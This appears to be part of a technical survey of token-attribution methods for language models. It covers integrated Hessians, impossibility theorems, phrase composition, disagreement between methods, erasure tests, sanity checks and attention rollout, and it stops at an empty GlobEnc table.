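SLALOM gives each token two numbers, a value and an importance. The value is the score the token would produce alone, and the importance determines how much it outweighs the other tokens. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. When up to ten random tokens were removed from a text, SLALOM predicted the change in output with a squared error up to 70 percent lower than that of the next best method. In a test that used only the ranking of tokens, it did about as well as SHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values.

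SLALOM includes only one kind of interaction between tokens, and it cannot represent negation. Its output is a weighted average, so it lies between the lowest and highest of the tokens' values. Suppose "interesting" has a value of +2 and "boring" has a value of −2, and "not" should reverse them. "Not" would need a value below −2 to bring "not interesting" to −2, but a value above +2 to bring "not boring" to +2, so no single pair of scores for "not" can do both. Leemann and colleagues state that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases, clauses or sentences.

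### Scores for pairs of words

A more direct remedy is to give each pair of words its own score. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from the fact that an integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the input. They apply integrated gradients to that function, which measures how much word $j$ affects the importance of word $i$. With a baseline of zero, their integrated Hessians are

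$$\Gamma_{ij}=x_i x_j\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 ab\,\frac{\partial^2 f(ab\,x)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,da\,db \qquad (i\neq j).$$

For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the second derivative is 1 and the integral of $ab$ is ¼, so $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ are both ¼. For the average of the two inputs, the second derivative is 0, so both pair scores are 0. The method therefore distinguishes the two functions, which integrated gradients could not do.

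A word's main effect is what remains of its integrated-gradients score after subtracting its pair scores. The main effects and pair scores add up to the change in output. In the product, each word has a main effect of ¼, although neither word changes the output without the other. Integrated Hessians divide the made-up classifier's score of −2 for "not interesting" into +1 for "interesting", −1 for "not" and −2 for the pair, whereas comparing the outputs with and without each word gives +2, 0 and −4. Both sets of numbers add up to −2, so choosing between them means choosing a rule for dividing credit.

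Janizek and colleagues compared two classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT correctly classified it as positive with 98.2 percent confidence, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" had a positive score. A convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6 percent confidence, and its main interactions were negative ones between pairs such as "movie" and "bad". These pair scores suggest why only DistilBERT classified the sentence correctly.

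Pair scores have practical limits. Many networks consist of linear pieces, where the second derivatives used to compute these scores are zero almost everywhere, so Janizek and colleagues first replace the sharp corners with smooth curves. A review of 179 tokens has 15,931 pairs, too many to read. A phrase like "not very interesting" can also have an effect that needs all three words, which a list of pairs doesn't show separately.

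### When complete scores are no better than guessing

Additive scores can mislead even about a single input that has no other inputs to interact with. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

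A score that satisfies completeness does not show whether the output rises or falls when an input increases slightly. Suppose two functions each have one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. The first function rises steadily from 0 to 1 over this range. The second rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires a score of $1-0=1$ for both, although near the actual input the first function is rising and the second is falling.

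The general theorem considers any two kinds of behaviour near the input and any rule for telling them apart from the scores. Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case probabilities of recognizing each kind correctly. For every complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss already achieves equality, with ½ and ½. The theorem requires a baseline outside the range of changes in question and a class of possible models rich enough to include functions that bend outside that range. Neural networks usually meet the second condition. The proof keeps the function fixed near the input and bends it elsewhere to give the score any desired value.

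This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that the scores are useless for a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on tables and images, but not text, and found that integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing on two practical tasks. The plain gradient always gives the correct answer for small enough changes, because it does not depend on a distant baseline. Completeness fixes the gradient's failure in flat regions, but it is a disadvantage when the question is local. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) separately proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

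Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. To study negation, one would compare the classifier's outputs for "interesting", "not interesting", "boring" and "not boring". These four runs would reveal the reversal rule in the made-up classifier.

### Whether transformers represent phrases

Phrase scores are worth computing only if the network processes a phrase as more than its separate words. In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2020) looked for evidence of this in the hidden states of five models. They compared the similarity of two phrases' vectors with human ratings of how similar their meanings are, and trained a small classifier to recognize paraphrases from the vectors.

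A model can easily pass both tests by detecting shared words. Yu and Ettinger therefore repeated the first test with 410 pairs of phrases that have the same two words in opposite orders, such as "law school" and "school law". For the paraphrase test, they chose pairs that shared exactly half their words, whether or not they were paraphrases. *Analyzing and Improving Compositionality in Neural Language Models* (Yu, 2021) reports each model's best result across all layers and several ways of forming a phrase vector.

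| Model | Similarity, all pairs | Similarity, words reversed | Paraphrases, all pairs | Paraphrases, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.565 | 0.201 | 95.1% | 64.4% |
| RoBERTa | 0.562 | 0.222 | 94.6% | 60.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.606 | 0.228 | 95.3% | 63.5% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.471 | 0.044 | 92.8% | 58.3% |
| XLNet | 0.568 | 0.070 | 94.2% | 63.1% |

When word overlap is controlled for, the correlations fall by more than half and the paraphrase classifier's accuracy is not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. Most of what seemed to be information about phrases therefore came from the words in them. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because they are the best results from many layers and vectors.

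Further training helped little in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (Yu and Ettinger, 2021). Training the models on sentence pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings did not improve the phrase vectors overall, perhaps because the task allowed a shortcut, since the distance between the swapped words was enough to classify 71 percent of the pairs. Training on sentiment labels for phrases of different lengths raised BERT's correlation for reversed words from 0.201 to 0.359, but lowered RoBERTa's.

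A recurrent model that builds phrase vectors explicitly, by combining words according to the sentence's grammatical structure, did no better in Yu's tests. Its correlation for reversed words was about zero. In another test, a classifier used the sentence vector to decide whether a particular verb was negated, in sentences that always contained a negation and a second verb. It was right 92.6 percent of the time with the vector from the model's ordinary word-by-word part, but only 51.1 percent with the vector from its grammatical part. A classifier can therefore find information about negation in one part of a network even when it can't find it in the part designed for phrases.

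Newer models appear to give a different result. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) studied models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI that convert a whole text into one vector. They predicted the vector of a compound such as "bookstore" from the vectors of "book" and "store". Adding the two gave an average cosine similarity of 0.77 to the true vector, compared with 0.87 for the best learned rule. They concluded that these models are highly compositional and that BERT is much less so.

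But the two groups mean different things by composition. Nagar and colleagues consider a vector compositional if it can be predicted from its parts, while Yu and Ettinger look for meaning beyond the parts. A model that represented every phrase as the sum of its word vectors would do perfectly in the first kind of test but fail the test with reversed words, because word order doesn't change a sum.

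Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested the hidden states and answers of models from four families, including Llama 2 and Gemma 2, on questions that required combining an adjective with a noun. For example, a runner who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. In all the models, simple classifiers predicted the correct answer from the hidden states better than chance, usually best in the middle layers. The models' own answers varied far more. On one task, the basic 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 78 out of 100, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 18.

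The hidden states thus contain information that the models do not reliably use. It is less clear how much of this information concerns phrases, because a classifier could do better than chance by recognizing adjectives such as "alleged". Dhar and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline but, unlike Yu and Ettinger, did not control for individual words.

These results do not show that transformers fail to combine words. DistilBERT classified "this movie was not bad" correctly, so it must have combined "not" with "bad" somewhere. It may have combined them at the classification token, or in a form useful for sentiment but not for judging similarity. A phrase score can detect the effect of this combination without showing where it happened.

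### A phrase score still describes behaviour

Like integrated gradients, Shapley values, SOC scores and integrated Hessians are implementation invariant, which means they are the same for any two networks that compute the same function, even if the networks compute it differently. For example, one network might reverse the value of "interesting" at that word's position in the third layer, while the other combines "not" and "interesting" only at the classification token in the twelfth.

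Contextual decomposition is a partial exception, because it follows the phrase through the network's operations. Its scores could differ between the two networks, but the difference would depend partly on the averaging rule for nonlinear functions, and the final score would not show which layer reversed the adjective.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that such methods explain predictions "without elucidating the mechanisms by which model works". Dhar and colleagues suggest changing the hidden states and measuring the effect on the answer. This is how researchers test whether a network uses the information it contains in circuit-level accounts.

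## How far methods, tests and trained models agree

Nobody knows the true importance of each word to a trained network, so researchers cannot check a heatmap against it. They look for consistency instead, by applying two methods to the same network and text, putting one heatmap through two tests of faithfulness, or applying one method to two networks.

Disagreement means something different for methods, tests and trained networks. Two methods may disagree because one is wrong or because they measure different things. If two tests rate the same heatmap differently, the rating depends partly on the choice of test. Heatmaps from two networks should be similar if the networks compute their outputs in the same way, and should differ if one has learned something the other has not.

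### Different methods on the same network

Jain and Wallace had treated attention weights as faithful only if they agreed with gradients and deletions. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) repeated that comparison with newer methods and added a transformer, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They used two sets of film reviews and three sentence-pair tasks, and scored 500 texts per task in each of three training runs.

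For DistilBERT, they used rollout to combine the attention weights of all layers. The other methods were LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GradSHAP and DeepSHAP. DeepLIFT passes the difference between the actual input and a reference input back through the network. GradSHAP and DeepSHAP both approximate Shapley values; GradSHAP builds on integrated gradients and DeepSHAP on DeepLIFT. The table gives the range of the mean Kendall's τ over the five tasks.

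| Methods compared | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and any other method | 0.05–0.27 | 0.01–0.32 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11–0.29 | 0.21–0.65 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05–0.22 | 0.25–0.87 |
| GradSHAP and DeepSHAP | 0.04–0.18 | 0.22–0.81 |
| Integrated gradients and GradSHAP | 0.39–0.55 | 0.65–0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP | 0.45–0.60 | 0.58–0.87 |

In the BiLSTM on film reviews, attention correlates with the other methods at no more than 0.25, while those methods correlate with one another at 0.44 or more. Jain and Wallace had used this pattern as evidence against attention. The pattern disappears in DistilBERT, where hardly any of the methods agree unless one builds on the other, so low agreement with gradients is not evidence against attention in particular.

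The disagreement between GradSHAP and DeepSHAP is the most damaging because both are supposed to approximate the same Shapley values, so at least one must approximate them poorly in DistilBERT. Most other pairs of methods measure different quantities, so their disagreement does not show that either method is faulty. For example, deletion and Shapley values gave the word "interesting" different scores for the made-up classifier that reverses an adjective after "not", and both scores were correct.

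Agreement between two methods is weak evidence that both are right. Integrated gradients and GradSHAP agree largely because they share a procedure, and any error in that procedure would affect both. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods. They doubt that there is a single ideal ranking of words by importance, especially when two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other and neither clearly matters more.

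They also show that rank correlation can exaggerate a disagreement. For one film review, nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically", yet the average correlation between them is 0.01 because they order the remaining words differently. They suggest instead asking people whether the explanations match human intuition for the use at hand, but this would measure plausibility, not faithfulness. In future work, they plan to build artificial tasks in which the correct ranking is known in advance, which would be better suited to testing faithfulness.

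### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. All but one considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. One participant recalled a loan refusal where the applicant's bankruptcy contributed to the refusal in one explanation and weighed against it in another.

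Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap\text{top}_k(B)|}{k}.$$

Suppose that for "The film is not interesting" one heatmap ranks "not" first, "interesting" second and "film" third, while another ranks "interesting" first, "not" second and "is" third. They share two of their top three words, so feature agreement is 0.67. A stricter measure, which also requires each word to have the same rank in both, gives 0. The 0.67 is only slightly above chance, since two random choices of three words out of five would share 0.6 of them on average. In a long review, 0.67 would be far above chance.

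Krishna and colleagues applied such measures to six explanation methods, eight models and four datasets, and found frequent disagreement. According to Neely and colleagues, the disagreement persisted whether the comparison used a fixed number of top features or a fixed percentage. Irrelevant words at the bottom of the ranking therefore cannot fully explain the low correlations.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Both samples are small, but they suggest that people often choose a heatmap out of habit.

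*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods part of a network's training. This gives users more consistent explanations, but of a different network. In a linear network, gradient × input, integrated gradients from a zero baseline, and replacing an input with zero all give the same scores. Training for agreement could therefore succeed by making a network closer to linear around its inputs, in which case the explanations might improve. It could also succeed by making the methods err in the same way, and we cannot tell from agreement alone which has happened.

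### One heatmap under two erasure tests

An erasure test may help when heatmaps disagree, because it compares each one with the network's behaviour. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether the result depends on how words are removed. They kept the 20 percent of tokens that a heatmap ranked highest and either deleted the rest, which shortened the text, or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the dataset. They first filtered out replacement words that would give away the label.

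If $s$ is the model's score for its original answer, the share of the prediction that survives is

$$\frac{s(\text{kept tokens})-s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text})-s(\text{empty text})}.$$

Their example is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which scores 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a score of 0.72, which preserves 79 percent of the difference between those two scores. When random words replace the removed ones, the score is 0.61, which preserves only 39 percent.

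Basu and Chakraborty then repeated the calculation with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. A heatmap's win rate is the share of these random sets that its selected tokens beat, so a useless heatmap should score about 50 percent. Without this comparison, general damage to the text can look like evidence that the tokens were well chosen. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. The table shows some win rates for attention, averaged over all layers and heads.

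| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, film reviews (IMDb) | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, film reviews (IMDb) | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, single sentences (SST-2) | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The choice of test can also reverse the ranking of the methods. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention scores slightly higher than the gradient in the deletion test (86.4 to 83.7 percent) but far lower in the replacement test (42.6 to 83.4 percent).

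Such reversals are the exception. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55 percent as positive evidence, and switching tests moved attention's win rate across that threshold in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task. Deletion tended to give higher win rates than replacement on short texts and lower ones on long reviews, probably because a review that has lost four fifths of its words no longer resembles normal text.

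Some heatmaps also did worse than chance, as measured by the random sets. With deletion, this was true of 18 of 56 English combinations, and 14 of those 18 were gradient heatmaps. In several sentences, the gradient in Llama 3.1 ranked the opening "a" highest and adjectives such as "gorgeous" low. Deletion and replacement agreed on these cases, so the heatmaps are more likely to be flawed than the tests.

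### Languages, prompts and the amount of text kept

Basu and Chakraborty also tested the models on sentiment in six other languages. For LFM2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, the gradient had a win rate of 73.4 percent on French reviews and attention had 59.6 percent. For Qwen 2.5, attention was slightly ahead on German, at 82.7 percent to 80.4 percent.

The French result was not stable across experiments. In a second experiment on the same model, which also kept 20 percent of the tokens, the gradient's lead shrank from 13.8 points to 2.9. When the test kept only 10 percent, attention led 76.6 to 60.2. GPT-2's results vary even more. Its attention heatmaps for French had a win rate of 15.8 percent in the main experiment, far worse than chance, but 49.0 percent in the second. Differences of a few points between methods in this study therefore mean little.

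It is also unclear whether language causes the differences, since the French and German reviews come from different collections. Basu and Chakraborty checked this by translating the same English sentences into both languages. With the original collections, GPT-2's win rate was 15.8 percent for French and 52.4 percent for German. With the translations, it was 37.6 percent for French and 34.1 percent for German. They therefore report that the results depend on the combination of model, language, dataset and test, and do not rank the languages.

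The wording of the prompt also affects which method does better. With one prompt for SST-2, GPT-2's attention heatmaps scored 72.7 percent and its gradient heatmaps 62.0. With a shorter prompt, attention scored 43.4 percent and the gradient 55.2. On sentence pairs, the gradient's win rate ranged from 14.7 to 68.6 percent depending on the prompt. But GPT-2 chose the right one of three labels only about a third of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve, so there may have been little reasoning for the heatmaps to reflect.

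These tests check whether the chosen tokens affect the prediction. Basu and Chakraborty call this behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from mechanistic faithfulness, which one can assess only by examining the network's internal representations.

Huang and Chan had found that a test can also favour a heatmap because its scores are higher. The older test, which they corrected, uses each score as the probability of keeping a word. With scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for three words, it keeps 1.5 words on average, but with 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01 it keeps 1.07, although both heatmaps rank the words identically. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention and the standard gradient methods kept 17 to 21. Random scores therefore beat all of these methods on how well the kept words preserved the prediction. Only Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words, scored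 slightly higher.

Their correction raises all the scores of a heatmap to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability has a fixed value $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi .$$

Squaring the first three scores in the example gives the second three, so the corrected test treats the two heatmaps as equal. After the correction, random scores again ranked below the gradient methods on this measure, but the results still depend heavily on the dataset when the test removes the high-scoring words. In the model where gradient saliency clearly beat random scores on average, two thirds of its advantage came from one set of yes-or-no questions. On both sets of film reviews, random scores did slightly better than gradient saliency.

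Huang and Chan also distinguish two effects of removing a word. The network loses the word's content, and the attention weights it computes for the remaining words change. One version of their test includes both effects by letting the weights change. Another focuses on the word's content by fixing the weights at their values for the full text. A heatmap could therefore do well in one version and badly in the other without any error in either test.

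### Remnants that keep the prediction

A deeper problem with keeping a few words and checking that the prediction stays the same is that a network can keep its answer on text that people answer less accurately from. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) introduced input reduction, which uses gradients to score each word's importance and repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring word for as long as the network's prediction stays the same. People were less accurate with only the reduced texts than with the originals, while the networks, by construction, still gave their original answers. The effect appeared in tasks with paired inputs, in sentiment analysis and in a quiz game.

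The paper attributes this to overconfidence and to excessive sensitivity to small changes in the input. Training usually does not teach a network to be less certain when most of a text is missing. Further training that rewarded uncertainty on the reduced texts lessened the problem. If this account is right, the remaining words can preserve the prediction even when they were not the basis for it in the full text. In that case, a heatmap that marks those words passes the test when it should fail.

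Another possibility is that the remnant contains real evidence that people cannot recognize. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found image classifiers that stayed confident when 95 percent of the picture was masked and people could no longer make out anything relevant. Pixels from the borders were also enough to train and test a classifier, which suggests that the borders contained patterns that really did correlate with the labels. A heatmap that marks those patterns could be faithful even though it would look absurd.

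### Heatmaps as a guide for a second translator

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps by whether they help another network learn, rather than by removing words. They computed heatmaps for a trained translation model, the teacher, and fed them into the attention layers of an untrained student, which then learned from 220,000 sentence pairs. They reasoned that a heatmap should help the student translate if it captures how the teacher's output depends on its input.

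Each map has one score for every pair of a source word and a translated word. The most effective method was to multiply the student's attention scores by the map before the softmax. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did this either in the encoder, where the model combines information from different source words, or in the cross-attention, where it uses information from the source to write the translation. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure the overlap of word sequences with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Value zeroing measures how much a hidden state changes when one token's value vector is set to zero.

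| Map given to the student | German, encoder | French, encoder | German, cross-attention | French, cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 25.6 | 19.9 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 24.7 | 26.3 |
| Gradient × hidden state, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 42.1 | 28.6 | 29.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 28.5 | 31.7 |
| Gradient saliency | 33.8 | 37.9 | 26.1 | 27.8 |

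In the encoder, attention maps worked much better than gradient maps for training the student. Random maps lowered the BLEU scores to 23.0 for German and 24.9 for French, so the useful maps contain information about the translation. They contain it because Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed them from the reference translation. The student also received these maps during testing, so the BLEU scores partly measure how well it could use information about the sentence it had to produce.

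This arrangement probably favours attention, because attention maps consist of the same kind of weights that the student computes with. A follow-up experiment by Nourbakhsh and colleagues also suggests this. They trained another transformer to reproduce each kind of map from the source and the translation. The more often it identified the three highest-scoring source words, the more the map had helped the student, with correlations of about 0.88 to 0.97 across the eight methods. Attention maps were the easiest to reproduce. A method can thus do well because its maps suit a transformer, whether or not they describe what the teacher did.

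Nourbakhsh and colleagues also processed the maps unequally. They averaged attention over all layers and heads, but took most of the gradients at the first layer and reduced each one to its length, which discards the sign. The student's German score was 33.7 with gradient × input at the first layer and 37.7 with gradients taken at the last encoder layer. Some of attention's lead may therefore come from the choice of layer.

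In the cross-attention, which links the source to the translation, the order reversed for German and French, with integrated gradients helping a little and attention maps not helping at all. For Arabic, the attention map reduced the score from 40.7 to 26.3. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the maps mislead a student model when its wording departs from the reference, because each column of the map still corresponds to a particular word of the reference.

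Attention is not always the best method, even in the encoder. When the attention maps came from a larger teacher, mBART, three of the four ways of combining them with the student's own scores made German translation slightly worse than using no map. mBART put most of its attention weight on the last source token, much as BERT does with its separator token. Value zeroing, which takes the value vectors into account, raised the German score with all four.

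Nourbakhsh and colleagues also had the student imitate the teacher's own translations instead of human ones, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. Attention and value zeroing again performed best. But these maps were also derived from the output that the student had to reproduce. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's context-free model, the experiment can show that a map is useful to a second network, but not how the first one works.

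### Networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. In another test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

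The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. The maps had looked convincing because people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

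With gradient × input and integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after many layers had become random, but the signs of the scores soon bore no relation to the original ones. For example, suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 0.8, and the trained network's gradient is (0.3, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4). Gradient × input gives (0, 0, 0.2, 0.32). With random weights the gradient might be (−0.1, 0.6, −0.4, 0.3), which gives (0, 0, −0.4, 0.24). Both maps highlight the last two pixels, because pixels with a value of 0 always score 0. Someone looking only at the brightness of the maps would see the same shape, even though the third pixel's score has changed from positive to negative.

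The norms of word embeddings could affect text explanations in a similar way to how dark backgrounds affect image explanations. If a language model has random upper layers but keeps its learned embeddings, gradient × input will tend to give larger scores to words whose embeddings have larger norms, whatever the rest of the network does.

The reason a heatmap must depend on the learned weights is simple. Write $E(x,\theta)$ for the heatmap of a text $x$ in a network with learned constants $\theta$, and let $\theta'$ be random constants. If

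$$E(x,\theta)=E(x,\theta'),$$

the heatmap fits the untrained network as well as the trained one. In a transformer, the constants include the matrices that determine how much of "not" reaches the position of "interesting", and those that determine what the feed-forward block does with the result. Training is what makes these operations produce a negative phrase. A heatmap that stays the same when all of them become random contains no information about what training added, so it cannot describe how the network learned to transform the words.

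A method can reasonably ignore a change of weights that leaves every output the same, as implementation invariance requires. But randomising the weights changes the outputs, so implementation invariance does not justify a method that gives the same explanation afterwards.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a pass shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it represents them correctly. A program that shaded words according to the last digits of the weights would pass. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to an image transformer and finds that its maps change strongly when its weights are randomized. The paper infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which does not follow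 from this result.

Later work has also questioned how to run and interpret the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirms that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights, but notes that the results depend on how one draws those weights. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), a handwritten 3 was still visible with gradient × input after randomization. The paper treats this as a defect, and its modified version of the method removed the shape. Whether the original method failed depends on whether one compares the maps by visible shape or by sign.

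### A language model and its smaller copy

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, instead compared networks whose heatmaps ought to be similar. They trained smaller networks to imitate an LSTM, a transformer and a QRNN (a faster kind of recurrent network), all of them language models. The transformer had 16 layers and its copy had 4. They then correlated each model's heatmaps with those of its copy.

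They also checked whether a heatmap stayed the same after harmless substitutions, such as "the woman bought the boy a gift" for "the nun bought the son a gift". They used grammar to test plausibility. For instance, when a model predicts a singular verb, a singular noun should score highest among the nouns. They tested gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for 30 noisy copies of the input. The table gives the range over the datasets, with correlations in the last two columns.

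| Model and method | Plausible heatmaps | After substitutions | Model and copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient × input | 29–45% | 0.45–0.53 | 0.08–0.37 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 78–98% | 0.40–0.56 | 0.07–0.45 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 59–89% | 0.70–0.80 | 0.25–0.55 |
| QRNN, gradient × input | 24–67% | 0.22–0.57 | 0.15–0.23 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 50–79% | 0.17–0.24 | 0.01–0.14 |
| QRNN, integrated gradients | 70–80% | 0.39–0.62 | 0.26–0.39 |
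| Transformer, gradient × input | 55–78% | 0.37–0.55 | 0.10–0.29 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 84–99% | 0.60–0.78 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 73–85% | 0.48–0.54 | 0.22–0.45 |

SmoothGrad is the most consistent method for the transformer and the least consistent for the QRNN, so no method is reliable for every architecture. Plausibility is a poor guide to consistency. In the LSTM, SmoothGrad produced the most plausible heatmaps, but they changed much more after harmless substitutions than the heatmaps from integrated gradients did.

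The correlations between a model and its copy may be low because the heatmaps are unreliable, or because the copy reaches similar outputs in a different way, in which case the correct heatmaps would differ. Ding and Koehn assume that imitation gives the copy a similar decision mechanism, but they cannot verify this. The uncertainty is especially large for gradients, because functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. Adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its output by at most 0.01, but can change its derivative by as much as 10. Averaging over noisy inputs removes much of this variation, which may be why SmoothGrad did well in the transformer.

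A method can give highly consistent maps for a model and its copy without depending on either model. An edge detector would give identical maps for any two image classifiers, and a heatmap based only on word frequency would be identical for any two language models. Comparing a model with its copy is therefore informative only for methods whose maps change when the model's weights are randomized.

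Heatmaps that agree can leave the same doubt. In one sentence, the copy of the transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, and all three methods gave the highest score to a singular noun that was not the verb's subject. Either the copy had used the wrong noun to reach the right answer, or all three heatmaps were wrong in the same way. Even a perfect correlation between the copy's heatmap and the original model's would not show that both networks combined the words in the same way, since the copy has to do in 4 layers what the original does in 16.

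## Methods that follow the computation layer by layer

A single set of token scores omits a network's intermediate steps, so it cannot show whether two networks combine words in the same way. Several methods instead follow information from one layer to the next. A complete account of how a network processes "not interesting" would show where the two words' vectors mix, what the value vectors carry, what the feed-forward blocks change, how the words interact, and why an attention head puts weight on "not". So far, each method recovers only part of this.

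### Attention rollout and attention flow

In a deep layer, attention weights apply to mixed vectors instead of words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for this by tracing the weights back to the input. Their first method, attention rollout, averages a layer's weights over its heads into a table $W$, with one row for each position. It then adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the tables of successive layers:

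$$A^{(l)}=\tfrac12 W^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R^{(l)}=A^{(l)}R^{(l-1)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I .$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $R^{(l)}$ is the estimated share of token $j$ in the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$.

Suppose a text has two tokens and every attention weight is ½. Each row of $A$ then has 0.75 for its own position and 0.25 for the other. After two layers, a token's share at its own position is $0.75\times0.75+0.25\times0.25=0.625$. The first product represents information that stayed in place, and the second represents information that moved to the other position and came back. The other token's share is $0.75\times0.25+0.25\times0.75=0.375$.

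Attention flow uses the same tables but treats the weights as the capacities of pipes, and computes how much could flow between a position and a token. The smallest weight on a route limits the flow along it. In the example, a token's own position gets $0.75+0.25=1$ and the other gets $0.25+0.25=0.5$, so the scores no longer add up to 1. The calculation is also much slower for long texts, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

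Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for the raw attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement was much smaller for DistilBERT, a pretrained model, on film reviews. There, they compared the scores only with gradients, and all three correlations in the last layer were between 0.09 and 0.14.

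Rollout omits the value vectors, the normalizations and the feed-forward blocks. Reversing the sign of every value vector in the last layer would reverse everything that attention adds there but leave the rollout scores unchanged. Because the scores are never negative, they can represent only a blend of tokens, not one word reversing another. Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual connection count equally, which is doubtful because Kobayashi and colleagues measured a much smaller contribution from context in BERT. Abnar and Zuidema themselves urge caution because of these simplifications. They add that, without a correction, both methods favour the first tokens in text-generating models, because every later position can draw on them.

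### GlobEnc and its circular test

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the attention weights with the lengths of the weighted vectors, as in the norm-based analysis of a single layer. It also includes both residual connections and both normalizations. It leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward block because the block's nonlinear function prevents an exact split between tokens.

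The table shows how each addition changed the average rank correlation with a gradient score in BERT. This score is the length of the vector produced by multiplying a token's gradient and its embedding entry by entry.

| Steps included | Film reviews (SST-2) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|
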